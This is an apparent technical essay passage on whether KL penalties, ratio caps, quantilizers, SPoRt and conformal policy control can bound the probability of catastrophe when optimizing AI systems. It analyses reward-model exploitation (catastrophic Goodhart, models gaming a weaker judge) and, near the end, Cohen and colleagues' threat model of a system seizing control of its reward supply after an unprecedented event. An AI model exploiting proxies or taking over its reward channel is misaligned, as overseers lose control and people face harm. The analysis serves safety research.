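Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that without the penalty, the best possible model would produce only the single highest-scoring text. Researchers had seen milder forms of this collapse in translation, summarization and dialogue, where the trained models lost fluency and variety. Another reason for the penalty, more important here, is that a reward model makes mistakes, and its scores are most trustworthy for outputs like the ones it learned from. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, regard limiting the damage from these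 mistakes as the penalty's main purpose in RLHF.

To interpret a KL figure, we need to know whether it is per token or per answer, and that it is an average over prompts. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the divergences of successive tokens add up. An average of 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over an answer of 1,000 tokens. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, therefore advise developers to think about the total instead of the figure per token. Because the figure is also averaged over prompts, a model with an overall KL divergence of 0.1 nats may match the base exactly on 99 prompts out of 100 and diverge by 10 nats on the last.

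### What an average allows for one event

Let D be the KL divergence over one use of the system, p the base rate of catastrophe and r the probability of catastrophe under the trained model. A limit on r follows in three steps.

1. Sort everything that can happen into two outcomes, catastrophe and no catastrophe. By the data processing inequality, sorting cannot increase the KL divergence, so the divergence between the two-outcome distributions is at most D.
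2. Written out, this means r × ln(r/p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) ≤ D.
3. Separate the terms that contain p from those that don't. The terms with only r in them can lower the left side by at most ln 2, or about 0.69, and the term with 1 − p in it is never negative. Dropping that term leaves r × ln(1/p) ≤ D + ln 2, so r is at most (D + ln 2)/ln(1/p).

If the base rate is one in a million, ln(1/p) is about 13.8. A ratio cap of e^10, or about 22,000, then limits the probability of catastrophe to 2.2 percent. Limiting the average KL divergence to 10 nats is a much weaker restriction, despite the matching 10. The formula then allows a probability of up to 77 percent, or 76 percent if the inequality in the second step is solved exactly.

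A model can reach that figure by causing the catastrophe 76 percent of the time and otherwise behaving like the base. The catastrophe is then about 760,000 times as likely as under the base, and the logarithm of that ratio is 13.5. The remaining outputs are all less likely than under the base, so the logarithms of their ratios are negative, and the average over all outputs comes to 10. A ratio cap of e^10 rules out this model because the cap applies to every output separately.

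Even with a tighter KL budget of 0.1 nats, the trained model may still cause the catastrophe in 1.2 percent of uses, which is 12,000 times the base rate.

Cohen and colleagues compare KL divergence with total variation distance, another common measure, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any one event. If this distance is at most δ, the probability of catastrophe is at most p + δ. A limit of 0.01 therefore allows a catastrophe in 1 percent of uses even if the base never causes one.

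Cohen and colleagues prove that when a policy maximizes expected reward within a limit on total variation distance from the base, the only actions that become more likely are those with the highest achievable reward. This holds even when the base perfectly imitates trusted people. Moving 1 percent of the probability counts the same against the limit whether it goes to a common action or to one nobody has ever taken, so the optimizer moves as much as it can to the highest-scoring action. If the base imitates a clerk who never forges signatures, but forging scores best, a system with a limit of 0.01 will forge a signature 1 percent of the time.

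The table gives the highest probability of catastrophe that each constraint allows.

| Base rate p | Ratio cap of e^10 | KL divergence of 10 nats | KL divergence of 0.1 nats | Total variation distance of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2.2 percent | 76 percent | 1.2 percent | 1 percent |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0022 percent | 52 percent | 0.68 percent | 1 percent |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.0000022 percent | 39 percent | 0.47 percent | 1 percent |
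| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 percent |

Making the base a thousand times safer lowers the limit a thousandfold under the ratio cap, but only from 76 to 52 percent under a KL budget of 10 nats, because the KL formula depends on the logarithm of p. Most of the effort of finding a safe base is therefore wasted if the only guarantee comes from an average KL divergence.

Cohen and colleagues write that a KL limit keeps very bad outcomes very unlikely if they are unlikely under the base. This is true of outcomes the base can never produce, as the last row of the table shows, but a language model normally gives every possible text a probability above zero. If an outcome has a one-in-a-million probability under the base, the claim holds only for KL budgets far below the 10 and 20 nats per conversation that Cohen and colleagues allowed in their experiments with a learned imitator.

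A KL budget of 10 nats is enough by itself to keep the probability of catastrophe below one in a million only if p is about 1 in 10^4,300,000 or smaller. An event that happens once in a million uses contributes only a millionth of its log probability ratio to the KL average, so that log ratio has to reach about ten million to use up the budget. With 0.1 nats, p would still have to be about 1 in 10^43,000. Nobody could justify such a small number without a proof that the event was impossible. The ratio cap of e^10 needs a base rate of about 1 in 22 billion, which is demanding but imaginable.

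A developer could instead use a smaller KL budget. If the base model's probability of catastrophe, p, is one in a billion, a budget of about six millionths of a nat keeps the trained model's probability below one in a million, but it leaves almost no room to improve the model. The budget has to be this small because a rare event adds little to the penalty even when it becomes much more likely. Raising the probability of catastrophe from one in a trillion to one in a million adds only about 13 millionths of a nat.

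### Heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues study how a small KL divergence affects an average score rather than a single probability. They model the proxy score as true value plus error. The effect depends on whether the score is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. If it is, a model can have an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base distribution.

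Their proof builds such a model.

1. Choose a high threshold t. Under the base, the score exceeds t with some tiny probability Q(t).
2. Raise that probability to c/t, where c is a fixed number. Multiply the probabilities of all outputs above the threshold by the same factor, and scale the others down evenly to make room.
3. Every output above the threshold scores more than t, so together these outputs contribute at least c/t × t = c to the average score, however high the threshold is.
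4. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) × ln(1/Q(t)). With a heavy tail, ln(1/Q(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence goes to zero as t rises. With a lighter tail, the logarithm grows at least in proportion to t and the KL divergence does not vanish.

They show that this also holds for language models. A model writes one token at a time and the reward depends only on the finished text, so the right token probabilities can produce any desired distribution over finished texts.

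"Catastrophic Goodhart" describes the result as disappointing but not dangerous. If true value is light-tailed, a model with almost no KL divergence from the base has almost the same average true value as the base. Its enormous proxy score comes from rare errors in the proxy, so the developer gains almost nothing. The paper calls this failure catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The same failure occurs when optimization means keeping only outputs above a score threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the kept outputs falls back to the base's average as the threshold rises.

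The construction becomes more worrying if the heavy-tailed quantity is harm. Suppose that under the base, harm exceeds any level t above 1 with probability 1/t², which gives an expected harm of 2. Applying the construction with c = 100 gives these policies:

| Threshold t | Base probability of harm above t | New probability of harm above t | KL divergence | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 | 0.13 nats | about 200 |
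| 1 million | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0017 nats | about 200 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 10^18 | 1 in 10 million | 0.0000024 nats | about 200 |

By expected harm, all three policies are equally bad and about a hundred times worse than the base. Suppose instead that the people responsible define a catastrophe as any harm above 10,000 and accept a probability of at most one in a million per use. The first policy causes a catastrophe once in 100 uses and the second once in about 10,000, so they reject both. The third causes one about once in 9 million uses, so they accept it. As the threshold rises further, the probability of catastrophe falls towards the base rate while expected harm stays at about 200.

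This supports the critics' point that closeness to the base does not limit expected loss, and the point holds without a large change in behaviour. It also supports the reply's claim that the probability of catastrophe can stay low. But under the third policy, harm above a billion is 10^11 times as likely as under the base. Even if that more extreme set were fixed in advance, the KL divergence would not usefully limit this ratio. The only assurance would be that the absolute probability is still one in ten million. A ratio cap of 100 would rule out all three policies and keep expected harm below 200.

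Kwa and colleagues prove that the average of a light-tailed quantity approaches its average under the base distribution as the KL divergence goes to zero. If harm is light-tailed, a small enough KL budget would therefore limit expected harm too. Whether an AI system's harms are light-tailed is an empirical question, and a designer worried about catastrophes can hardly assume they are.

#### Tests on reward models from 2024

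Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores from two open reward models of the time, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha, were heavy-tailed. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 sequences written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked light-tailed, except that Starling's scores on random tokens could have been either light-tailed or heavy-tailed.

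Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched directly for texts that Starling scored highly. The best one was so improbable under the chatbot that producing it 1 percent of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. In the theorem, by contrast, a very small KL divergence is enough for enormous gains.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, since both reward models are small and old. Kwa and colleagues could not search all the possible texts, which number more than 10^2000, and they thought future sources of reward might well have heavy-tailed errors. The tests also examined only the reward models' scores, and a model whose scores are all ordinary can still give a good score to a text that causes enormous harm.

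They don't claim that training would normally find the policies in their proof. With a fixed penalty weight, they think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence will both grow. They are more worried about developers who hold the KL divergence at a set value. Once the average score is large, a model can raise it further without increasing the KL divergence by making its exploits more extreme and its ordinary answers worse.

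### The cap that a fixed penalty implies

A defender of the reply can answer much of this well. The arithmetic above applies to any model with a given KL divergence, but training under a KL penalty aims at one particular model. If the reward is bounded, the probability that model gives any output is at most a fixed multiple of the base model's.

Korbak and colleagues give the formula. The model that maximizes the average score minus λ times the KL divergence gives each output x the probability

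π(x) = B(x) × e^(score(x)/λ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. It equals the average of e^(score/λ) under the base. Suppose all scores lie within a range of width R. The numerator is at most e^(highest score/λ), and Z, being an average, is at least e^(lowest score/λ). Dividing one by the other gives π(x)/B(x) ≤ e^(R/λ), so the optimum has a ratio cap of C = e^(R/λ).

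The limit of C × p on the probability of catastrophe, and the matching limit on expected harm, then apply in full.

The cap depends sharply on the penalty weight λ. For a reward between 0 and 1, the cap is e^(1/λ), so it is 2.7 when λ is 1, the familiar 22,000 when λ is 0.1, and 72 billion when λ is 0.04. In the earlier example, with a million uses and a base rate of one in a billion, the cap could be at most 10, which requires λ to be at least 0.43.

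Training with a small penalty can make rare outputs far more common. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with a version that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to draw the right objects in the right places. In 128 attempts at each prompt, the trained version solved 20 prompts that the original never solved. With 1,024 attempts, the original solved half of those 20. Bhatnagar concludes that the training mostly turned rare successes into frequent ones. The developers wanted this, but under the formula, a rare failure with a high score would become more frequent in the same way.

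Three conditions have to hold before anyone can rely on the cap.

The reward must have a known range. An automatic check that returns 0 or 1 has one, but early RLHF used reward models whose scores had no limit. A developer can clip such scores. Kwa and colleagues agree that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but they warn that clipping can distort the goal. If a trading system's profits are clipped, a large loss and a ruinous one receive the same reward once both pass the lower limit. The reward may then penalize ruin too little, but the system can still make ruin at most C times as likely as it is under the base.

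The weight on the KL penalty must also stay fixed. Kwa and colleagues note that developers often adjust it during training to hold the KL divergence near a target. The cap then depends on the final weight. If a high score is hard to reach from the base, the weight may have to fall substantially before the model moves far enough to meet the target, which raises the cap.

The hardest condition to meet is that training must reach the optimum, because real training only approximates it. It follows from Korbak and colleagues' analysis that a model's KL divergence from the optimum equals the shortfall in its penalized score divided by λ. With λ = 0.1 and a shortfall of 0.01, the divergence is 0.1 nats. The limit for a single event then applies again, with the optimum in place of the base. If the optimum would cause a catastrophe once in a million uses, the trained model could cause one in up to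 1.2 percent of uses.

That is a worst case, since training errors have no obvious reason to fall on catastrophic outputs. But the penalized score can't rule it out, because a model that meets the cap and one that exceeds it by a factor of thousands may differ in score by only 0.01. Ruling it out takes evidence about the training process. A developer who needs the cap could enforce it when the system produces an output, for example by comparing the output's probability under the trained and base models and rejecting it if the ratio is too high.

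### KL penalties in current training

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the KL penalty as part of standard RLHF, where it discourages the model from drifting from a known reference. Much of the recent work on reasoning instead bases the reward on an automatic check of whether a mathematical answer is right or a program passes its tests. Many developers have weakened or dropped the penalty in this work.

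*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open language model, removes the KL penalty to let training change the model more freely. It describes this as common practice and reports that removing the penalty caused neither over-optimization nor instability. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and mathematics problems, removes the penalty because computing it requires a copy of the original model, and the two models together didn't fit in the memory of the two processors used. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, keeps a KL term but varies its strength by subject, because DeepSeek found that a weak penalty or none could work better for mathematics.

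Researchers who keep the penalty often do so to make training work. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), which studies ways to estimate KL divergence during training, reports tests in which some forms of the penalty stabilized training on outputs from slightly outdated versions of the model. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to write database queries, uses the penalty to keep the model trying varied outputs early on. The penalty's weight starts at 0.005, falls to 0.001 after 40 training steps and reaches zero after 80. Without the penalty, a standard measure of output variety fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps, and accuracy stopped improving sooner. Because the weight ends at zero, the penalty does not cap how far the finished model can diverge from the base distribution.

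The reference model can also change during training. The comparison runs in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) penalized divergence from a recent snapshot of the model being trained, rather than from a fixed original, with a weight of 0.04. Without this penalty, training collapsed when reward came only at the end of a task. But the penalty limits divergence only from the latest snapshot, so a probability that doubles with each snapshot grows about a thousandfold after ten.

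The usual weights are also far too small for the reply. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) includes a run with a weight of 1 as a deliberately severe test, far above common values such as 0.04. For a reward between 0 and 1, that severe test is the setting with a useful cap of 2.7, while the common value gives 72 billion. (The correspondence is rough, because many training methods rescale the rewards within each group of outputs.)

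A weak KL penalty gives no guarantee about rare events, and one recent experiment suggests that it also does little to prevent ordinary exploitation of a reward model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training Llama-3.1-8B on scores from a second language model that judged its answers without reasoning first. The researchers tried penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, as well as no penalty, and had a stronger model judge the results. The trained models exploited the weaker judge to a similar degree at every weight. The experiment covers only one pair of models, but the researchers note that the result agrees with a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who found no measurable benefit from the penalty when a more reliable judge was used to assess it.

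KL divergence has also been used to pull a model towards systems that have already been heavily optimized, rather than towards a cautious original. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek first used reinforcement learning, with settings close to its earlier ones, to train specialists in fields such as mathematics and programming. It then trained the final model to minimize a weighted sum of its KL divergences from more than ten of these specialists. Even a perfect match would make the final model only as safe as the specialists, whose rate of catastrophe is not that of the model DeepSeek started from.

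## Robot controllers held close to a tested policy

A KL penalty alone provides neither a usable ratio cap nor an estimate of the base rate. *SPoRt* (short for Safe Policy Ratio; Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) provides both for robot controllers, which makes it the most complete working version of the reply. It runs a trusted controller thousands of times and counts the failures, then trains a faster controller that may raise the probability of any action by at most a fixed factor. The count and the factor are enough to calculate a limit on the faster controller's failure rate before it takes any action.

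### From a failure count to a limit

The trusted controller is the base policy. At each time step it receives sensor readings and draws an action at random from a distribution that depends on them. Each use of the system is an episode of at most T time steps. A failure is any violation of a rule that a computer can check from the episode's record, such as "reach the goal in time and never touch the hazard on the way". The method has five steps.

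1. Run the base policy N times under ordinary starting conditions and count the failures.
2. Turn the count into an upper limit on the base rate, ε_base. This is the failure probability at which so few failures in N runs would be a one-in-ten-million coincidence. If there are no failures, the limit is about 16/N, which is the earlier 3/N rule at a much higher confidence level.
3. Choose a per-step cap, α, which is the largest factor by which the new policy may raise the probability of any action in any situation.
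4. Take a policy that is good at the task and, at every step, replace its action distribution with the closest one that respects the cap. The result is the constrained policy.
5. The constrained policy's probability of failure in one episode is then at most ε_base × α^T.

The last step holds because the probability of a whole episode is the product of the probability of the starting situation and, for each step, the probability of the action and the probability of what the world does next. Only the action probabilities differ between the two policies, and each is at most α times its base value. Every episode is therefore at most α^T times as likely as under the base policy, so α^T is the ratio cap C for one use of the system, which gives the usual limit of C × p.

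This doesn't require a model of the world, but the world has to respond to both policies in the same way. Cloete and colleagues extend the theorem to a world that has changed since the tests, provided there is a cap on how much more likely each of the world's responses has become. This cap is hard to know for a real robot.

The fourth step is a geometric problem. Both policies draw their actions from bell curves, so the solver can adjust the centre and the width of each curve. The constrained policy's curve must be narrower than the base's, because far from the centre a wider curve exceeds a narrower one by any factor you like. For a single action, if σ_base and σ are the two standard deviations and d is the distance between the centres, the largest ratio is

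(σ_base/σ) × e^(d² / (2(σ_base² − σ²)))

With α = 1.1, this lets the average action move by only about 9 percent of the base's standard deviation. A base policy whose actions barely vary leaves almost no room for improvement, so Cloete and colleagues trained theirs to vary its actions. The solver takes milliseconds, and if it fails, the robot can use the base policy.

The task policy can come from elsewhere, such as a simulator where crashes do no damage. It can also learn while running on the robot, in which case only the constrained version ever controls the robot, so the limit applies to every training episode too.

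### How the cap compounds

Even a per-step cap of 1.1 multiplies the base limit by 1.1^100, or about 13,800, over 100 steps. A base rate of one in a million then becomes a limit of 1.4 percent.

The real increase is usually much smaller than the product. As Cloete and colleagues explain, the calculation lets a policy's probabilities sum to more than 1. They have to sum to exactly 1, so a policy can't make every action 1.1 times as likely. How much the product overstates the risk depends on how failures happen.

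Suppose the base policy nudges a robot left or right with equal probability at each of 100 steps. A constrained policy nudges it left 55 percent of the time, the most that α = 1.1 allows. If the robot fails only when at least 80 of the 100 nudges go left, the probability of failure rises from about 1 in 1.8 billion to 1 in 6.7 million. The table compares this with two simpler cases.

| What it takes to fail | Increase in the probability of failure |
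|---|---|
| One fatal action, equally unlikely at every step | at most 1.1 times |
| At least 80 nudges out of 100 to the left | about 270 times |
| All 100 nudges to the left | about 13,800 times |

The full product is reached only when failure requires a long series of small pushes in the same direction. The insulin controller's slightly low doses come close to this case. A designer who doesn't know how failures happen has to assume the case in the bottom row.

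Cloete and colleagues reduced the compounding by having the controller make fewer decisions. They made it decide one tenth as often, so each decision lasted up to 100 simulator steps. They also cut the time limit from 100 decisions to 21, because by the end of training the base policy needed only about 14 on average.

A robot that decides less often reacts more slowly. A shorter time limit turns slow successes into failures, which raises ε_base, so an intermediate limit is best. Cloete and colleagues look for it by recalculating the base limit for each possible T and picking the T that permits the largest α. If they compare 100 time limits on the same runs, the chance of error could grow from one in ten million to one in 100,000, which is still negligible. When a rule only forbids crashing, though, a shorter time limit helps only if the robot actually stops when the time is up.

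### The robot experiment

The task comes from Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot problems for safety research. A small robot on a flat surface must reach a goal area within the time limit without first entering a hazard. It senses the distance to the goal and hazards in 16 directions and controls its forward drive and turning.

Cloete and colleagues ran the base policy about 10,000 times and obtained an ε_base of 0.9 percent. By their formula, that value implies about 45 failed runs, an observed failure rate of roughly 0.45 percent. ε_base is about twice the observed rate because the confidence level is very high.

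They then tried two ways of making the robot faster. In the first, they trained a task policy only to reach the goal, so it drove straight through the hazard, and they applied the cap after training. In the second, they trained the task policy under the cap from the start. They tested each policy for 1,000 episodes at every value of α. The table shows the results for the policy trained under the cap.

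| Per-step cap α | Theoretical limit on failure | Limit from the 1,000 test episodes | Average steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the base unchanged) | 0.9 percent | about 2.5 percent | 14.0 |
| 1.12 | 10 percent | about 2.5 percent | about 13.7 |
| 100 | none | about 2.5 percent | about 12.0 |

The theoretical limit reaches 100 percent at an α of about 1.25 and is useless beyond that. The limit from the test episodes stays at 2.5 percent up to α = 100. It starts above 0.9 percent only because 1,000 episodes are weaker evidence than 10,000. At the same confidence level, 2.5 percent corresponds to three or four failures in 1,000, which is about the base policy's rate. So there is no sign that the policy trained under the cap failed more often than the base, even when α was far outside the range where the theoretical limit is useful.

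The policy that ignored the hazard did worse. At α = 100 it reached the goal in about 11.3 steps, but its average path crossed the hazard and its failure rate rose substantially. But when α was below 1.25, its test limit also stayed near 2.5 percent, which supports the reply's claim that the protection doesn't depend on the quality of the optimizer.

The robot gains very little speed within the guarantee. Raising the theoretical limit from 0.9 to 10 percent made it 2.1 percent faster. Cloete and colleagues call the looseness of this limit the most obvious limitation of their method, and they recommend the method for tasks with few steps.

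Testing the constrained policy directly also gives a better limit than the theory once α exceeds about 1.05. The theory is still useful because it gives a limit before the first test, which can justify running that test. Engineers could then treat the tested policy as a new base and repeat the process. But each round takes thousands of runs, and the constrained policy always varies its actions less than the base, so each round leaves less room to change the policy in the next.

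### Capping each step or the whole course

Quantilizers have the same difficulty, and MIRI already warned when it announced Taylor's work that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. With q = 0.01, the cap is 100 per round, which multiplies to 10^20 over ten rounds.

Quantilizing once, over complete ten-round plans, keeps the ratio cap for the whole course at 100 but gives up most of the performance. Suppose 1 percent of the base's choices in any round are excellent. A quantilizer that acts round by round makes an excellent choice in all ten rounds. Only 0.4 percent of complete plans drawn from the base contain two or more excellent choices, so the top 1 percent consists mostly of plans with one or two.

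A cap on the whole course is more flexible than an equal cap on every step, because the policy can depart further from the base policy at the steps where it matters. A total cap of 100 over 100 steps allows a factor of 1.047 at every step, 2.5 at each of five steps, or 100 at a single step. Cloete and colleagues' theorem already permits a different cap at each step. A controller could also keep a running product of its ratios and return to the base policy when the product reaches the total cap.

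*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* describes another way that choosing among whole policies can go wrong. If one faulty state displays a high reward but is worth nothing, and many routes lead into and out of it, most of the top-scoring policies collect their reward from that state. Drawing at random among those policies then gives little protection. The paper's remedy is to draw at random among rewarding states instead, then follow a policy that collects reward in the chosen state. If rewarding states are plentiful and at most 0.1 percent of all states are faulty, the agent's long-run average reward is at most about 0.06 below the maximum of 1.

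Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, applied the quantilizer's idea to sequences of decisions in 2018. Her quantilal control compares how often the constrained policy and the base policy visit each state over the whole run, counting earlier visits more heavily. As *Computing an exact quantilal policy* sets out, the aim is to maximize

average reward − η × (the largest ratio of the new visit frequency to the base's)

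The weight η reflects how much hidden harm the designer fears. The formula comes from imagining an opponent who can attach hidden penalties to states, as long as the average penalty under the base policy is at most 1. The opponent does the most damage by putting the whole penalty on the state whose visits have increased the most proportionally, so only the largest ratio matters.

Capping the ratio of the constrained policy's time in each state to the base policy's removes the compounding over steps. If the base policy spends a millionth of its time in a wrecked state and the largest ratio is 10, the constrained policy spends at most 1/100,000 of its time there, whether the run has ten steps or ten thousand. The remedy that worked in the insulin simulator compares frequencies of a similar kind, but it limits an average of the ratios, so it doesn't cap the ratio for a single rare state.

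Kosoy also shows that a computer can find the best policy exactly in polynomial time. But the calculation needs a finite list of states and a complete table of what each action leads to, which Cloete and colleagues do without. Each state must also record everything that matters, so if harm depends on the order of events, the state must include enough of the history to show that order.

### Using the safe policy's failures to choose the cap

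Cloete and colleagues use only the number of failures. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) also use the base policy's record of which actions failed, which lets them set a much less cautious limit. Their method comes from conformal statistics, a family of techniques that use past data to give guarantees about new cases without assuming a particular model of the data.

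The method starts with a safe policy, an untested optimized policy, and a target for the average loss. The loss can be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Intermediate policies are built using a clipping level, b. Each action is assigned the smaller of its probability under the optimized policy and b times its probability under the safe one, and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. Raising b from near zero to a very large value moves the resulting policy from the safe one to the optimized one.

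Because of the rescaling, an action can become more than b times as likely as it was under the safe policy. Suppose the safe policy takes a risky action 10 percent of the time and the optimized policy takes it 80 percent of the time. With b = 2, clipping gives both the risky action and its alternative a value of 0.2, so after rescaling each has a probability of 50 percent. The risky action is then five times as likely as under the safe policy.

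To choose b, the method estimates the risk of each intermediate policy from the safe policy's record. It weights each past case by the probability of its action under the intermediate policy divided by that action's probability under the safe policy.

Suppose the safe policy handled 100 cases and failed in 5. If a new policy is three times as likely to take the actions that failed and 0.9 times as likely to take the others, the 5 failures count as 15 and the 95 successes as 85.5. The method then adds one imaginary failure with the largest possible weight, here 3, to allow for the unknown next case. The estimated risk is 18 out of 103.5, or 17 percent. If the new policy were half as likely to take the failed actions, and the largest possible weight were still 3, the estimate would be about 5 percent.

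The search starts at the smallest b and increases it until the estimated risk first exceeds the target. Choosing the largest b whose estimate is within the target would favour policies whose estimated risk is too low by chance.

In effect, the method estimates how far optimization favours the actions that fail, a quantity that a quantilizer's designer had to assume. Prinster and colleagues can estimate it because their safe policies fail often enough for failures to appear in the data.

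#### What the guarantee covers

The theorem limits the average loss to the target plus a correction, which depends on how much the chosen b would change if one past case were swapped for another. With losses of 0 or 1, a target of 10 percent and an average change in b of 5 percent, the probability of failure is at most 14.5 percent. With graded losses, the theorem limits only the expected loss, and it requires the loss to have a known maximum.

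The average also covers the cases the system meets and the random data used to choose b. A method can meet a 10 percent target even if it gives a harmless policy for half of all possible data sets and a policy that fails 20 percent of the time for the other half. It can also meet the target if all the failures fall on one kind of patient. Prinster and colleagues say their guarantee is better suited to decisions about deploying a system to a population than to decisions about one individual. SPoRt also averages over starting situations, but its limit on the base rate holds with near certainty for the particular policy tested.

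*Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) also limits a probability, in this case the probability of treating someone whom the treatment would harm. But it doesn't use a ratio cap or a base policy that acts over time.

#### Experiments and assumptions

In one of two main experiments that test policy control directly, a learning program chooses which records to study next from data on robot arms, aircraft wings and healthcare use. Prinster and colleagues marked some records as off limits and set a 20 percent target for choosing them. The method kept to the target while the program's predictions improved, and in some cases they were better than without the control.

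The other experiment imitates the design of biological molecules. A small language model with 14 million parameters proposes sequences of 32 symbols, some of which are infeasible. More than 80 percent of its proposals were soon infeasible without control. Control made this rate follow the chosen target, and targets above 60 percent gave slightly better final results than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer trials.

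A third experiment, on medical question answering, tests a related method that filters out doubtful claims without changing the policy. The method kept the share of false claims at or below every target and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives.

These results show that a limit chosen from data can leave room for real improvement, while SPoRt's worst-case limit leaves little. But the method needs more assumptions. The safe policy must already meet the target, the mix of cases must stay the same, and the system must be able to calculate the probabilities of its own actions. The theorem also assumes exact weights, which in principle involve every possible ordering of the past data. Prinster and colleagues approximate the weights because the exact calculation is too large, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the version they ran.

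### Why the failures have to be survivable

A failure in these experiments means a robot that touches a hazard or runs out of time, or a proposed molecule that nobody could make. The methods incur such failures as they run. The base policy in SPoRt failed several times while it was learning and about 45 more times while its failures were being counted. Cloete and colleagues suggest doing the early training in a simulator or with a safety harness. The faster controller then trained for 30,000 steps, or about 2,000 episodes. At a limit of 10 percent per episode, the guarantee would have allowed around 200 failures during this training.

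*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* has a stronger version of the same requirement. Its simple agent explores until it has visited every state at least once, and its guarantee assumes that the agent can never get trapped. If an irreversible mistake were possible, the agent would make it during this exploration.

Lower targets quickly require impractical amounts of data. To keep the limit at one in a million while allowing a tenfold increase per episode, SPoRt needs a base rate below one in ten million, which at its confidence level takes about 160 million runs without a failure. Because conformal policy control adds an imaginary failure to its n past cases, its estimated risk can't fall below 1 in n + 1. A target of one in a million therefore requires about a million cases even if none of them failed, or about 100 million if the largest weight is 100 and the average weight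 is 1.

Operators can also learn from repeated small failures that an assumption no longer holds. If a warehouse changes its floor and the robots begin to slip, the collision count rises within days, and the operators can return to the base policy and measure again. They get no such warning about a catastrophe that has never happened, because a count of zero doesn't show whether the old limit still holds.

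## A learned imitator of trusted people as the base

Engineers can estimate a robot controller's failure rate by running it ten thousand times and counting the failures. For a catastrophe that has never happened, designers would like to rely on people's record instead. People have done most jobs for decades without causing such a catastrophe, so a system held close to what people do should share their low base rate. But a ratio cap and a KL penalty both require the probability that a person will write a particular sentence, which nobody can calculate. Designers therefore train a model to imitate people, whose real behaviour is the trusted policy, and hold the system close to that model, which is the base distribution. The p in C × p is then the model's rate of catastrophe, which may be much higher than the people's.

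### Close to the imitator but far from the people

Cohen and colleagues give a simple example of the problem. Suppose trusted people never take a certain action, the imitator takes it once in a thousand uses, and the constrained policy copies the imitator exactly. The constrained policy's KL divergence from the imitator is then zero, and its ratio cap is 1. The people's KL divergence from the imitator is only 0.001 nats, so the imitator is very good by the usual measure. But the constrained policy's KL divergence from the people is infinite, because it sometimes takes an action they never take.

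Training controls only the divergence of the people's distribution from the imitator's. It rewards the imitator for giving high probability to what people did, and giving some probability to things they would never do raises its training loss very little. To show from training results alone that the imitator causes a catastrophe less than once in a billion uses, a developer would have to know that its predictions were within about a billionth of a nat of perfect over a whole use. But nobody knows what a perfect score would be, because people are partly unpredictable.

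Caps on probability ratios can be combined by multiplying them. If the constrained policy's probabilities are at most 100 times the imitator's, and the imitator's are at most 3 times the people's, then the constrained policy's are at most 300 times the people's. But ordinary training doesn't guarantee the second cap, and in the example no finite cap would hold.

### Situations without precedent

The example doesn't show whether a good imitator would assign probability to dangerous behaviour, but Cohen and colleagues' main theorem gives a reason to expect that it would in situations absent from the training data.

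The theorem concerns an ideal learner called Solomonoff induction, which predicts what people do next by taking a weighted average of the predictions of every computer program that could predict it. Each program's starting weight halves for every extra bit of its length, so short programs count most at first. Programs then lose weight when they predict badly.

Let E be an event that has never happened before. The proof has five steps.

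1. Take any program that predicts people. Write a second program that runs the first one until E happens, and from then on takes actions that earn close to the highest possible proxy score.
2. The extra instructions take some number of bits, Δ. They have to describe E, the proxy and how high a score to aim for, plus a fixed amount of code for the search. The second program's starting weight is therefore at least 2^−Δ times the first one's.
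3. Until E happens, the two programs make identical predictions. No amount of past data can lower the weight of one relative to the other.
4. Add up the weights over all such pairs. Programs that switch to high-scoring behaviour after E hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight, so the imitator gives any course of action after E at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the optimizer gives it.
5. The logarithm of the ratio between the optimizer and the imitator is then never more than Δ × ln 2, so the KL divergence is at most about 0.69 × Δ nats.

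The optimizer incurs this divergence from the imitator only once, however long it goes on acting. It can also copy the imitator exactly until E happens, which adds no divergence and leaves the whole limit available for afterwards.

The bound doesn't depend on how the people in the training data behaved. Cohen and colleagues worry mainly about a system that could earn the maximum reward by taking control of whatever supplies it. "Do whatever earns the most reward" is a short instruction, so the imitator has to give it some weight in a new situation, even if the people it learned from would never behave that way.

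More training data helps only by making unprecedented events harder to describe, and it does this very slowly. To illustrate this, Cohen and colleagues ask readers to compare the simplest thing that happened to them for the first time last month with the simplest new thing in their second month of life. They prove that the description length of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

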